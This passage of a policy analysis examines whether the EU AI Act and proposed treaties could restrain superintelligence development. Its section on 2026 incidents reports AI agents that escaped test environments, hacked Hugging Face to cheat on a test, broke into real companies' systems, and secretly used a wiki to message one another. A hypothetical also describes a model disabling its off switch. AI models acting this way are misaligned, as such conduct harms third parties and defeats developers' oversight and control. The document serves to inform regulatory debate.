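The Act's defenders can fairly reject the claim that it ignores development. The Commission told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and longest stage in which a model learns from data. The Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout the model's life, including before release. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page shows that legislators expected evaluations "in particular prior to" the first placing on the market. A company therefore cannot train a model in secret and leave its safety work until just before launch.

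The leading AI companies sell in Europe, and their best internal models often become products. For a model that will be sold there, the Code includes much of what a campaigner would want during development: tests for dangerous abilities, a decision on whether to continue, and a halt if the risk is too high.

But the argument concerns when the duties begin for a model that the Act covers. Pistillo warns against confusing this with the separate question of whether the Act covers a model that its developer never intends to sell in the EU. Campaigners worry most about a company building something close to a superintelligence, and such a company might well keep the system for its own use, where the Act would have least effect. It could earn more that way than by renting the system out, and it would avoid helping its competitors.

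### Banned practices and the 2026 amendments

Article 5 is the only part of the Act that prohibits AI outright. It bans certain practices, including social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. These bans apply to particular uses of AI, whatever the system's capability, so a company could build a superintelligence without breaking Article 5. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a superintelligence that a state built solely for its army.

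The EU had an opportunity to change this in 2026, when it amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). Holistic AI's *EU AI Act* counts 36 changed articles and six new ones. The amendments took effect on 27 July. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028. They also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers and added two prohibitions to Article 5, on apps that create fake nude images of real people and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions began to apply on 2 December 2026.

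The amendments kept the 10²⁵ threshold and the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn. They also kept 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, although they delayed the high-risk duties. Legislators who wanted a simpler law were therefore willing to keep the part that deals with loss of control. But the two new bans in Article 5, neither of which covers superintelligence, show that the EU can extend that article quickly when a harm is familiar and visible.

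The fines reflect the same priorities. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a company that breaks a prohibition in Article 5 can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €35 million. The maximum fine for a provider that neglects a systemic risk is less than half that, even if the risk is that people lose control of the model.

### Agents that left their test environments

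Since the incidents of 2026, lawyers have had real cases to argue about. The incidents involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. None of the agents was a superintelligence, but several escaped while their developers were still testing them, the stage at which it is least clear whether the Act applies.

The attack on Hugging Face that Nicolaï raised in The Hague took place in July. Two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. The Next Web reported that they hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test whose answers were stored there. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

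Fortune (2026) reported that on 31 July, as the Commission presented its new enforcement team, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations' systems. Anthropic later explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Unlike OpenAI's models, they did not have to break out of their test environment, but they discounted signs that the targets were real. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test, after finding information online and guessing passwords that it took to be part of the exercise.

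OpenAI had two earlier cases. In May, models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software, and the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required. In the other case, OpenAI agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the company's leadership had known for weeks.

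The wiki case exposes a weakness in the reporting rules. The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied. Yet a regulator worried about loss of control would especially want to know about hidden communication between AI agents. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. The rules also depend on the provider noticing the incident, and nobody responsible for monitoring the agents had noticed this one.

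The Hugging Face case is harder for the Commission. If the duties in Article 55 begin only when a model goes on the market, OpenAI can argue that it had none for an unreleased research model. That argument is weaker for Sol if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe at the time. OpenAI could also argue that it was doing what Article 55 requires, because the article mandates adversarial testing and the models escaped during a test. The Commission's best reply would be that the duty to mitigate risks covers those from development, and that testing a dangerous model properly includes containing it.

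Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no consensus on how the AI Office's powers applied to models still in testing. He called the AI Act product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. Gori also mentioned the EU's product liability rules, which matter more now that the Commission has withdrawn its AI Liability Directive. A manufacturer can argue under those rules that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He wondered whether that argument should be enough for an AI system, or whether regulators should ask what the company had done to prevent it.

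### The investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic when its powers began, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office thought the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The article described the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

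Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in general terms that October. They went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the security questions included whether providers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. That question makes sense only if the Commission believes it may examine what happens inside a laboratory.

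Virkkunen was speaking on 9 October to the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can formally alert the Commission to a systemic risk. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The EU's institutions were therefore taking the campaigners' main scenario seriously, even though the law does not name it.

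On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Reuters item carried by the Cyprus News Agency, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). The proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, since any such effect would make it easier to show a risk at EU level.

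Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission might get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies would then be answerable for poor precautions, and the Commission would not have to prove that an unreleased model was on the market. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covered the incidents, because both happened during testing.

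The MEP Brando Benifei thinks the Commission has the powers it needs and should give the AI Office the staff and political support to use them. He told Soares that the Commission could "restrict or recall dangerous models placed on the EU market", which does not cover unreleased models. He does not want to ban research and prefers clearer rules, with fines large enough to deter irresponsible companies.

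If the Commission fines OpenAI over the unreleased model and the EU's courts uphold the decision, the Act will apply to more of the work inside laboratories than its critics expect, at least for companies that also do business in Europe. If the courts side with OpenAI, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover the stage at which a superintelligence would first appear. An appeal could take years, and AI companies would keep training larger models in the meantime.

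## European legislators who want binding international limits but not a ban

Brando Benifei thinks the Commission has the powers it needs to enforce the AI Act, but he has also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose supporters consider European rules insufficient. He and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, were among its first signatories in September 2025. It proposes a binding international agreement on what AI must never do. Benifei's two positions are compatible because the Act binds companies that do business in Europe, and EU law can do little about a laboratory that doesn't. A treaty could restrict such a laboratory if its government joined.

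### Two signatures for red lines

More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed the call at its launch, including Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Armangau reports that the signers welcomed the EU's legislation but thought a patchwork of national and European rules could not govern a technology that crosses borders by design. They wanted an independent body to put the agreed limits into practice. Besides the nuclear example, they suggested forbidding AI that impersonates people and the use of AI for mass surveillance.

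Neither MEP committed himself to a particular limit by signing, because the organisers leave the choice of limits to negotiators. Benifei, who co-chairs the Parliament's working group on AI, has since said that he does not want to ban research. A red line on mass surveillance would not conflict with that position, because it restricts how people use a finished system.

The signers cited existing treaties as precedents, including bans on biological weapons and human cloning. Cloning is the closer parallel to superintelligence, because governments tried to forbid it before anyone had cloned a person. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a worldwide ban on cloning human beings. Hardly any government defended the practice, but the talks failed because the United States and others insisted that the treaty also forbid cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the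 General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Negotiators on AI could likewise lose the limits that every government accepts by arguing over one that some reject, which is a reason to keep the list of limits short. The cloning talks also modestly support the case for a treaty on superintelligence alone, although governments disagree about superintelligence far more than they did about cloning babies.

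The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows why the signers want an independent body. It provides for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Chemical weapons have had an inspectorate since 1997, and one of its former heads, Ahmet Üzümcü, supports the red lines call.

### A debate about arms control

The European Parliament debated the global governance of AI in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026, ten weeks before the signers' deadline for governments. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes broad support for working with other countries, including the United States and China. Several members compared the potential risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons.

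Lagodinsky now wanted a "strategic AI restraint treaty", a more definite proposal than the one he had signed. It would resemble the arms control treaties that governments used to conclude, with binding rules and both the United States and China as members. He would build it on the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 and which produced the voluntary code of conduct the German government had cited in its answer to the AfD.

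That code is a better starting point than its voluntary status suggests. Under it, developers should test their most advanced systems, report incidents and watch for models that copy themselves or train other models. They should also not develop systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety. If governments made this last rule binding and took it literally, it would be close to a conditional ban. But China is not in the G7 and had no part in writing the code, so its government would have to accept rules that its rivals drafted or renegotiate them.

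"Restraint" in arms control has usually meant a ceiling. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers, but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. Both sides added warheads, so their arsenals grew while they kept to the agreement. An AI treaty would also need a measurable quantity to limit. Computing power is the obvious candidate, since the AI Act already uses it as a threshold, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. Countries could therefore respect a fixed ceiling and still end up with the systems they had hoped to avoid.

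Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He also wanted mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, a duty to report incidents, and liability requirements. IAEA inspectors check that countries have not diverted nuclear material from power stations to weapons, and the agency receives and passes on countries' reports of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. But it does not test reactors before they are sold, and it cannot close them. If it finds that a country has broken its commitments, it reports this to the UN Security Council. That last step would be awkward for AI, because the United States and China can each veto Council action against companies on their own soil.

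PauseAI's German group also takes the IAEA as its model, but it wants an international authority to approve the training of systems above a threshold, whereas Voss wants systems tested before they are sold. A company that kept its best model for internal use would need permission to train it under the group's plan, but might never have to submit it for testing under Voss's. Voss may also have meant the inspectors to cover laboratories, which would make the two plans more similar than his remarks on testing suggest.

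Michael McNamara, an Irish member who had led the Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, focused on which countries should take part in talks. "We have to start talking to people that we don't agree with," he said, referring to China and sometimes also to the United States. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, proposed that the EU begin by convening a Global Forum for the United States, China and the other big technological powers. The forum would not prohibit anything itself, but both a treaty like Lagodinsky's and a prohibition would need China's participation, and legislators would have to talk to China to learn what it would accept.

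Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member who had worked on those amendments with McNamara, told the Greens and Socialists in response that Europe could shape global rules only if it also led in developing AI. Lagodinsky replied that the reports of AI agents escaping from their test environments, and of systems getting better at hacking, were reasons to strengthen safeguards.

Legislators did not split along the usual left-right lines. Voss belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari, the European People's Party (EPP), yet he asked for more intrusive international oversight than several members to his left. A conservative can have good reason to prefer a treaty to another European regulation, since a treaty would also bind American and Chinese companies and so not put European ones at a disadvantage. A Green may want the treaty because the danger is global. Both can vote for the same agreement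 and still disagree about any rule that would apply in Europe first.

### What the Commission offered

Alexandra Geese, another German Green, told the chamber that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to the essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned about the risks of advanced AI. She objected to leaving the rules to the companies, though she did not doubt the warning. She cited former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had said that financial incentives lead companies to avoid oversight.

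Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, echoed Amodei's warnings in her State of the Union speech in September, according to Soares. That same month, a Commission spokesperson responded to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown by saying that the EU had everything in place. A politician can hold both views if she thinks that the danger is real and that the AI Act deals with it. The members who wanted a treaty agreed that the danger was real but doubted that the Act dealt with it.

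Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, spoke for the Commission in the October debate. He agreed that international engagement was essential because AI "knows no border", and said it was already happening in the G7, the G20, the UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the network of government institutes that test AI. The EU wanted to use these bodies to advance joint work on model evaluation, verification and security. This is useful groundwork because no treaty can function until countries can check one another's claims. But Lagodinsky and Voss had asked for obligations, and Síkela offered better cooperation instead. Of the bodies he listed, only the Council of Europe has produced a binding treaty on AI.

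### The withdrawn liability directive

Much of the debate concerned the AI Liability Directive, a proposal that the EU had given up. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm done by AI. Someone who sues a developer normally has to prove that the developer was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is very hard if nobody can explain why the system behaved as it did. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault led to the harmful output unless the company showed otherwise.

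The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and members had since called for it to be revived. Síkela told them that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents the national governments, and saw no prospect of an agreement soon. He said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

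Benifei disagreed. In an interview that Soares quotes, he said that fines under the AI Act can punish a company but compensate nobody, and that fault and causation remain difficult to prove when a system makes decisions by itself. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes, we call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and make the manufacturer pay, and that she saw no reason to treat Silicon Valley differently.

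The revised directive partly does what van Sparrentak wants. It treats software as a product, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it gives a right to compensation only to individuals, for injury, damaged property or lost data. A company in the position of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models hacked during a test, would have to rely on its country's ordinary law.

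Liability is a poor defence against superintelligence itself. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that exceeds everything it owns, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Liability could still change how companies behave before that point. A laboratory that expected to pay for every break-in by an escaped agent would probably work harder to contain its agents, and its insurers would ask about its containment measures.

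The directive's failure also suggests that a treaty would be hard to secure. The member states would have to give the Commission a mandate to negotiate one, but they could not agree on the burden of proof in civil cases, and limits on AI development would require far more of them.

### A resolution modelled on non-proliferation

Three weeks after the debate, on 12 November, the Parliament adopted a resolution that includes a call for an international agreement. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

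The resolution came from the Committee on Constitutional Affairs and dealt mainly with how AI affects elections and the EU's institutions. Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek member of the EPP, wrote the first draft, *Σχέδιο έκθεσης σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κεφαλογιάννης, 2026), dated 25 March. In one paragraph he described AI as a systemic global challenge, compared it to mid-twentieth-century nuclear technology, and argued that responsible governance required the timely negotiation of a dedicated worldwide convention or treaty. But in the next paragraph he proposed only that the EU consider such a framework further, to prevent systemic risks and secure democratic accountability.

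The systemic risks Kefalogiannis named were the spread of false information by chatbots and the loss of jobs. He did not mention superintelligence, loss of control or a prohibition. He argued for a treaty on the grounds that AI is fast, large in scale and not confined by borders, an argument that does not depend on fear of extinction.

In April the committee invited members of national parliaments, including those of countries that hope to join the EU, to discuss a possible international convention on AI, according to *The Institutional aspects of AI* (European Parliament, 2026). The committee approved its proposal in early October. *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (EUbusiness, 2026) summarises the proposal as demanding that technologies with global security and societal implications be subject to an international agreement "modelled on nuclear non-proliferation", with the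 EU in a leading role.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, but they promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire the weapons and agreed to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A similar treaty for AI would have to define what counts as the equivalent of a nuclear weapon.

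It could be the most capable models that exist today. The United States and China would then keep theirs, and the EU countries, with the possible exception of France, would be among those that forgo such models and open their data centres to inspectors. The Parliament probably did not want this, since its members called in the same resolution for the EU to scale up "European technology" and ensure its strategic autonomy in AI.

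The counterpart of nuclear weapons could also be superintelligence. No country has it, so none could claim the right to keep it, and every member of the treaty would renounce it as some countries renounced nuclear weapons. AI for medicine or industry would correspond to peaceful nuclear energy. Such a treaty would prohibit superintelligence worldwide, which is very nearly what ControlAI asks Canada and Germany to negotiate.

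Members could have voted for the resolution in good conscience whether they favoured or opposed a ban. I doubt many of the 405 who did had a ban in mind, though, because they also wanted safeguards that would not unnecessarily hamper innovation or competitiveness.

 

The vote is also an imprecise measure of support for a treaty. Members were deciding at the same time on a reform of European electoral law, new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and a small unit to monitor AI for the Parliament's committees, and some of the 133 may have objected to those.

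### The treaty that already exists

In March 2026 the Parliament had consented to the EU's joining the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a decision that, unlike the resolution, had legal effect. The vote was 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). Countries that join have to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

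The convention shows that a binding treaty can restrict very little. Its members must assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but they do not have to impose one. They may exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention generally does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use. A government could comply while a company on its territory built a superintelligence. China took no part in the negotiations. Kefalogiannis took note of the convention and then asked for a worldwide one, and he was right not to treat the existing convention as a substitute.

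### The Greens' motion in the Bundestag

On 25 September Germany's Greens, who are in opposition, put AI regulation on the Bundestag's agenda through an *Aktuelle Stunde*, a debate of short speeches that ends without a vote. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) reports that speakers from several party groups thanked them for it. Members of various groups wanted more safety in AI and more independence for Germany, according to *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

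The goal of binding international limits on AI can conflict with the goal of becoming more independent in it. A country becomes more independent mainly by building capable systems of its own, and a government that has just invested in them may be reluctant to negotiate limits on them. The two goals can also support each other, because a country with its own developers and experts is better able to judge what a foreign company tells it about safety.

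The Greens followed up with motion 21/8810, whose title translates as "Strengthen AI safety: effectively limit the risks of powerful AI systems". They want stricter safety rules for powerful and increasingly autonomous AI, and say the federal government should strengthen state oversight and press ahead with binding safety requirements, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026). The motion's title refers to limiting the risks of such systems, which is a different aim from limiting how powerful they may become.

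The motion would still require the government to change course. In July 2025 the government told the AfD that the AI Act already regulated these models and that it planned no further national rules. Germany has since set up an AI Safety and Security Institute, which might become part of the stronger oversight the Greens want. In October the AfD asked the government what the institute's concrete tasks were (Bundestag, *AfD will Details zum AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026).

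According to *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026), the Bundestag scheduled 30 minutes for the motion's first debate on 13 November and planned to then refer it to a committee, which would recommend that the chamber accept or reject it. The governing parties, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, have a majority and have agreed to vote together, so they normally reject opposition proposals. Matthias David Mieves, the Social Democrat who endorsed ControlAI's call for a ban, may therefore vote against a much milder text. Because of coalition discipline, such a vote would be weak evidence of his views on AI.

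### What each proposal would stop

The proposals for international limits differ from the proposal for a ban in what they would forbid and in what would halt development. They can sound alike, particularly when supporters of both mention nuclear weapons.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would check | What would trigger a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines call | Uses and behaviours that governments agree on | An independent body | A system or its user crosses an agreed line |
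| Lagodinsky's treaty | Breaches of binding rules built on the G7 code | For the negotiators to settle | For the negotiators to settle |
| Voss's inspection regime | Selling a system that nobody has tested | An inspectorate like the IAEA | Presumably a failed test before sale |
| ControlAI's Canadian and German texts | Developing superintelligence | The countries themselves, under "trust but verify" | The attempt to build it |

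Suppose a company in California uses an unreleased model to design its successor, and in one trial out of twenty the model disables its off switch.

Voss's rule on testing would not apply yet, because the company is not selling the model. The duty to report incidents might apply if it covered events inside laboratories, and an inspectorate could then ask questions. Lagodinsky's treaty might stop the project if it included a ceiling on computing power and the successor exceeded it. Below the ceiling, the company would have to show that it had assessed and reduced the risk.

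The red line against unauthorised self-improvement would not apply either, because the company's managers have authorised the work. The red line against systems that people cannot switch off would apply, so the company would have to stop and repair the switch. If the next hundred trials went well, it could resume the work.

Under a prohibition, the company would have to stop if it was pursuing superintelligence, even if the switch had worked in every trial. Red lines are based on the idea that engineers may be able to correct a failure of control, whereas supporting a ban means believing that at some level of AI ability they would no longer get the chance.

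The first approach has advantages for a legislator who is unsure whether superintelligence is possible, because it does not depend on a forecast. Inspectors would look for behaviour that people can describe in advance, such as a model copying itself to another server, rather than work out what a company hopes to build in five years. Governments that would never sign a ban might agree to a few such rules, and the inspectors, tests and reporting practices they set up would be useful if they later wanted to go further.

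A limit that takes effect when a system crosses a line works only if someone notices in time. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used an abandoned German wiki for two months before outside researchers discovered it, and those agents were far from superintelligent. If Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour are right that people might be slow to recognise the first superintelligent system, such a limit could take effect too late in the case that matters most. Negotiators could reduce the problem by drawing the lines early, for example at a model's first signs of resisting shutdown in a closed laboratory, and by giving inspectors access before training begins. Each step would bring them closer to the licensing authority that PauseAI's German group has proposed.

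## Objections that a ban would cost competitiveness or could not be enforced

An authority that licensed AI training would need the consent of governments that are spending heavily to catch up in AI. Many politicians in those countries think the greater danger is moving too slowly. Few of them have argued specifically against a ban on superintelligence. Most were attacking regulation in general or their own government's industrial policy, but their reasons also apply to a ban.

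### Falling behind and losing a say

The Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari said in the October debate in Strasbourg that Europe could not shape global AI rules unless it also led in developing the technology. Soares reports that she thought the Greens and Socialists, who wanted stricter rules, were on a "different planet", since American and Chinese companies were pulling ahead of Europe's.

Legislators from the far-right AfD had made a longer version of the argument in June. In their motion to the Bundestag, *Deutschland in die KI-Zukunft bringen*, Jünger, Rupp and colleagues (2026) warned that Germany was becoming a "digital colony" that buys expensive foreign products and gives up control of its data. They pointed to Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up celebrated in 2023 as Germany's answer to ChatGPT, which has since dropped out of the race to build the leading language model. They wanted to bring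 back nuclear power for cheap electricity and to cut EU bureaucracy by at least 80 per cent or, failing that, create a new organisation that would guarantee Germany's access to the single market. The Bundestag set aside an hour for the motion on 12 June (Hausding 2026, *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten*).

In Australia, Aaron Violi, the opposition's technology spokesman, told an industry audience in August that waiting for other countries would leave Australia "a rule-taker rather than a rule-maker". Violi (2026) added a military argument, quoting an Australian AI professor who thought second-rate AI would mean coming second in a conflict.

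The worry about dependence became more concrete in June. The United States suspended access to Anthropic's latest models, and within a week French and German ministers were calling for European AI sovereignty at a technology fair in Paris (Davies, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026). Between 70 and 80 per cent of Europeans use American AI models (The National, 2026). The US government knows that a European regulator who threatens to shut those models out also threatens European businesses. On 3 December President Macron was still urging Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment*, 2026).

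Kokalari's claim is too strong as a general rule. The EU wrote the AI Act and its data protection law without leading in either technology, and foreign companies complied because they wanted European customers. Leading would help more in negotiating a treaty, where a country with nothing to give up has less to bargain with. But it is doubtful that Europe can take the lead. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a companion to the coalition proposal from ControlAI and Conjecture authors, argues that once the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. The European Commission has offered €10 billion of public money towards up to seven large computing centres, less than a quarter of the $53 billion that the Chinese company Alibaba alone plans to invest.

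If the gap is going to widen anyway, a worldwide ban on superintelligence would help the countries that are behind by stopping the leaders from pulling further ahead. It would also allow most of what Violi asked for, since he said Australia's success "isn't about building the world's frontier models" but about applications for Australian problems. The AfD's legislators are harder to satisfy because they think Germany can still reach the top, but they also want ethical limits without exceptions and a human who always makes the final decision. In October their group asked the government about the risks and limits of large models, after learning how quickly Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws in existing software (the Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026)).

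This reply does not answer the military argument. If somebody could control superintelligence, a country that gave it up while a rival secretly built it would be worse off than one that had kept trying. The strength of this objection therefore depends on whether anyone could detect secret development.

### Whose interests a slowdown serves

On 16 September the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, responded to the heads of American companies who had called for slower AI development. Karadeglija quotes him as saying that such calls were "now coming from those at the top of the class". According to Xinhua's *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* (2026), he thought the leading company was obviously acting out of self-interest when it asked everyone behind it to slow down. Because Lescure is a minister, his opinion has more bearing on French policy than a legislator's signature would.

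European companies agreed with him. Mistral, the leading French developer, accused some of the industry's leaders of using the moment to push for rules that favoured them. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had made similar accusations since June, when he complained of "fear marketing" by American rivals (franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026)). Ben Brooks, who handles public policy for the German start-up Black Forest Labs, objected that artificial thresholds between large companies and newcomers would stifle innovation at the frontier.

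They have good grounds for suspicion. Safety rules cost a company with billions in revenue proportionately less than they cost a start-up, and an established company can afford to help write them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also asked the US government to loosen competition law so that AI companies could work together on safety, a request that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, called a red flag. Customers usually lose when competitors agree to hold back a product. Loupia (2026) reported in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* that American specialists in competition law worried that a joint slowdown would amount to an illegal agreement between rivals.

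All of this is an argument against a slowdown that the companies run themselves. Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt, told Xinhua that it is not real regulation if a few companies define dangerous AI and choose their own inspectors. His complaint is a reason for public rules. A treaty would take both decisions away from the companies, and a halt that governments impose by law is not a cartel. A legal halt would also hurt the leading companies most, because they are closest to building superintelligence and have raised money partly by promising to build it.

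A ban could still protect the leading AI companies if it set the limit on computing power in the wrong place. If the limit were above what today's best models needed, Mistral and Cohere could catch up, and the American lead would shrink. If it were below that level and the existing models stayed in service, the leaders would keep selling something that nobody else was allowed to build. The second outcome is a real possibility, because the campaigners most afraid of superintelligence want the lowest limits and also promise that people can keep the AI they already use. Negotiators could reduce the leaders' advantage by making them share access. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), cites a proposal to distribute the benefits of safe systems worldwide while a moratorium holds back more powerful ones.

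Lescure's alternative, according to the Cyprus News Agency, was for France and Europe to accelerate so that they could control any risks. That works only for risks that a capable developer knows how to control. Connor Leahy told Canadian legislators that nobody in any country knows how to control a superintelligence. If he is right, one built in Europe would be no safer than one built elsewhere.

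### A probability nobody can calculate

Speaking the same day beside Canada's AI minister, Gomez complained that extinction percentages are a "gut vibe check" presented as a measurement. He wanted policy to be based on existing technology and what people can foresee in the near future.

Engineers can estimate how likely a nuclear reactor is to fail because they have tested its pumps and valves and know how often each one breaks. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no such data on how it might fail. Surveys of AI researchers don't provide it either, because they only average guesses. A government that bans a technology based on such estimates also gives up benefits, such as cures for common diseases, that may be just as large as the harms and just as hard to calculate.

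Campaigners sometimes reply that even if the true risk is one in a thousand, a hundred times lower than 10 per cent, the expected loss among eight billion people is eight million lives. This is a poor answer to Gomez, because it multiplies a number he rejects by a very large one, and the same calculation would make almost any invented danger look serious. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases could use equally invented numbers to argue against any delay, since about 60 million people die every year.

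A better reply is that if nobody can calculate the risk, the companies cannot show that it is small, and the licensing rules for reactors that Leahy described to senators require the developer to show this. On this view, the lack of a calculation that Gomez points out is a reason to halt development until someone can produce one. The reply assumes that superintelligence should be regulated like reactors rather than ordinary software, which Gomez would presumably dispute. He asked for evidence about technology that exists, and the incidents of 2026, in which models under test broke into real companies' systems, are such evidence. They show that developers fail to contain systems far weaker than a superintelligence, although they don't show that anyone would die.

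In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), ControlAI's founder, Miotti, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Waiting for better evidence is sensible when it will arrive before the damage does. Gomez's preference for focusing on what people can foresee in the near future is reasonable if progress is gradual, but risky if AI systems start to improve one another faster than legislators can respond.

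### The case that a ban would change nothing

The hardest objection for campaigners in Canada, Europe and Australia is that the companies they want to stop are based elsewhere. If Canada, Germany and Australia all banned superintelligence, the laboratories in California and Hangzhou would carry on. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) supports closing the way to superintelligence but concedes that a developer can generally get around a local ban by moving.

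Opponents can also argue that it may soon be too late for a worldwide ban. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will, in the long run, probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. It suggests that steering AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. Gabriel Alfour and Leahy, who want a ban, told the House of Commons ETHI Committee that building superintelligent systems gets easier over time and that governments have found export controls on software very tricky to enforce. They concluded that governments should act quickly, though a sceptic could conclude from the same facts that a ban is not worth attempting.

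### What a middle-power coalition could do

A paper from ControlAI and its sister organisation Conjecture proposes an answer for countries that can neither win the race to superintelligence nor order the superpowers to stop. A country that does nothing has to ally itself with one superpower, then hope that the superpower keeps control of what it builds and treats its ally decently once it has overwhelming strength. The paper argues that most middle powers would do better to act together to deter anyone from developing superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate first.

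The members would first ban superintelligence at home, limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and let one another's inspectors check compliance. They would give up little, because almost none of them is close to building a superintelligence. They would then press non-member countries, and their best means of doing so is the supply of chips.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Without ASML's machines, spare parts and engineers, chip factories could not expand or maintain production of the processors that AI companies use. The Netherlands has refused to let ASML sell these machines to China since 2019, which provides a partial test of withholding them. The restriction slowed Chinese chip-making, but Chinese developers still built strong models.

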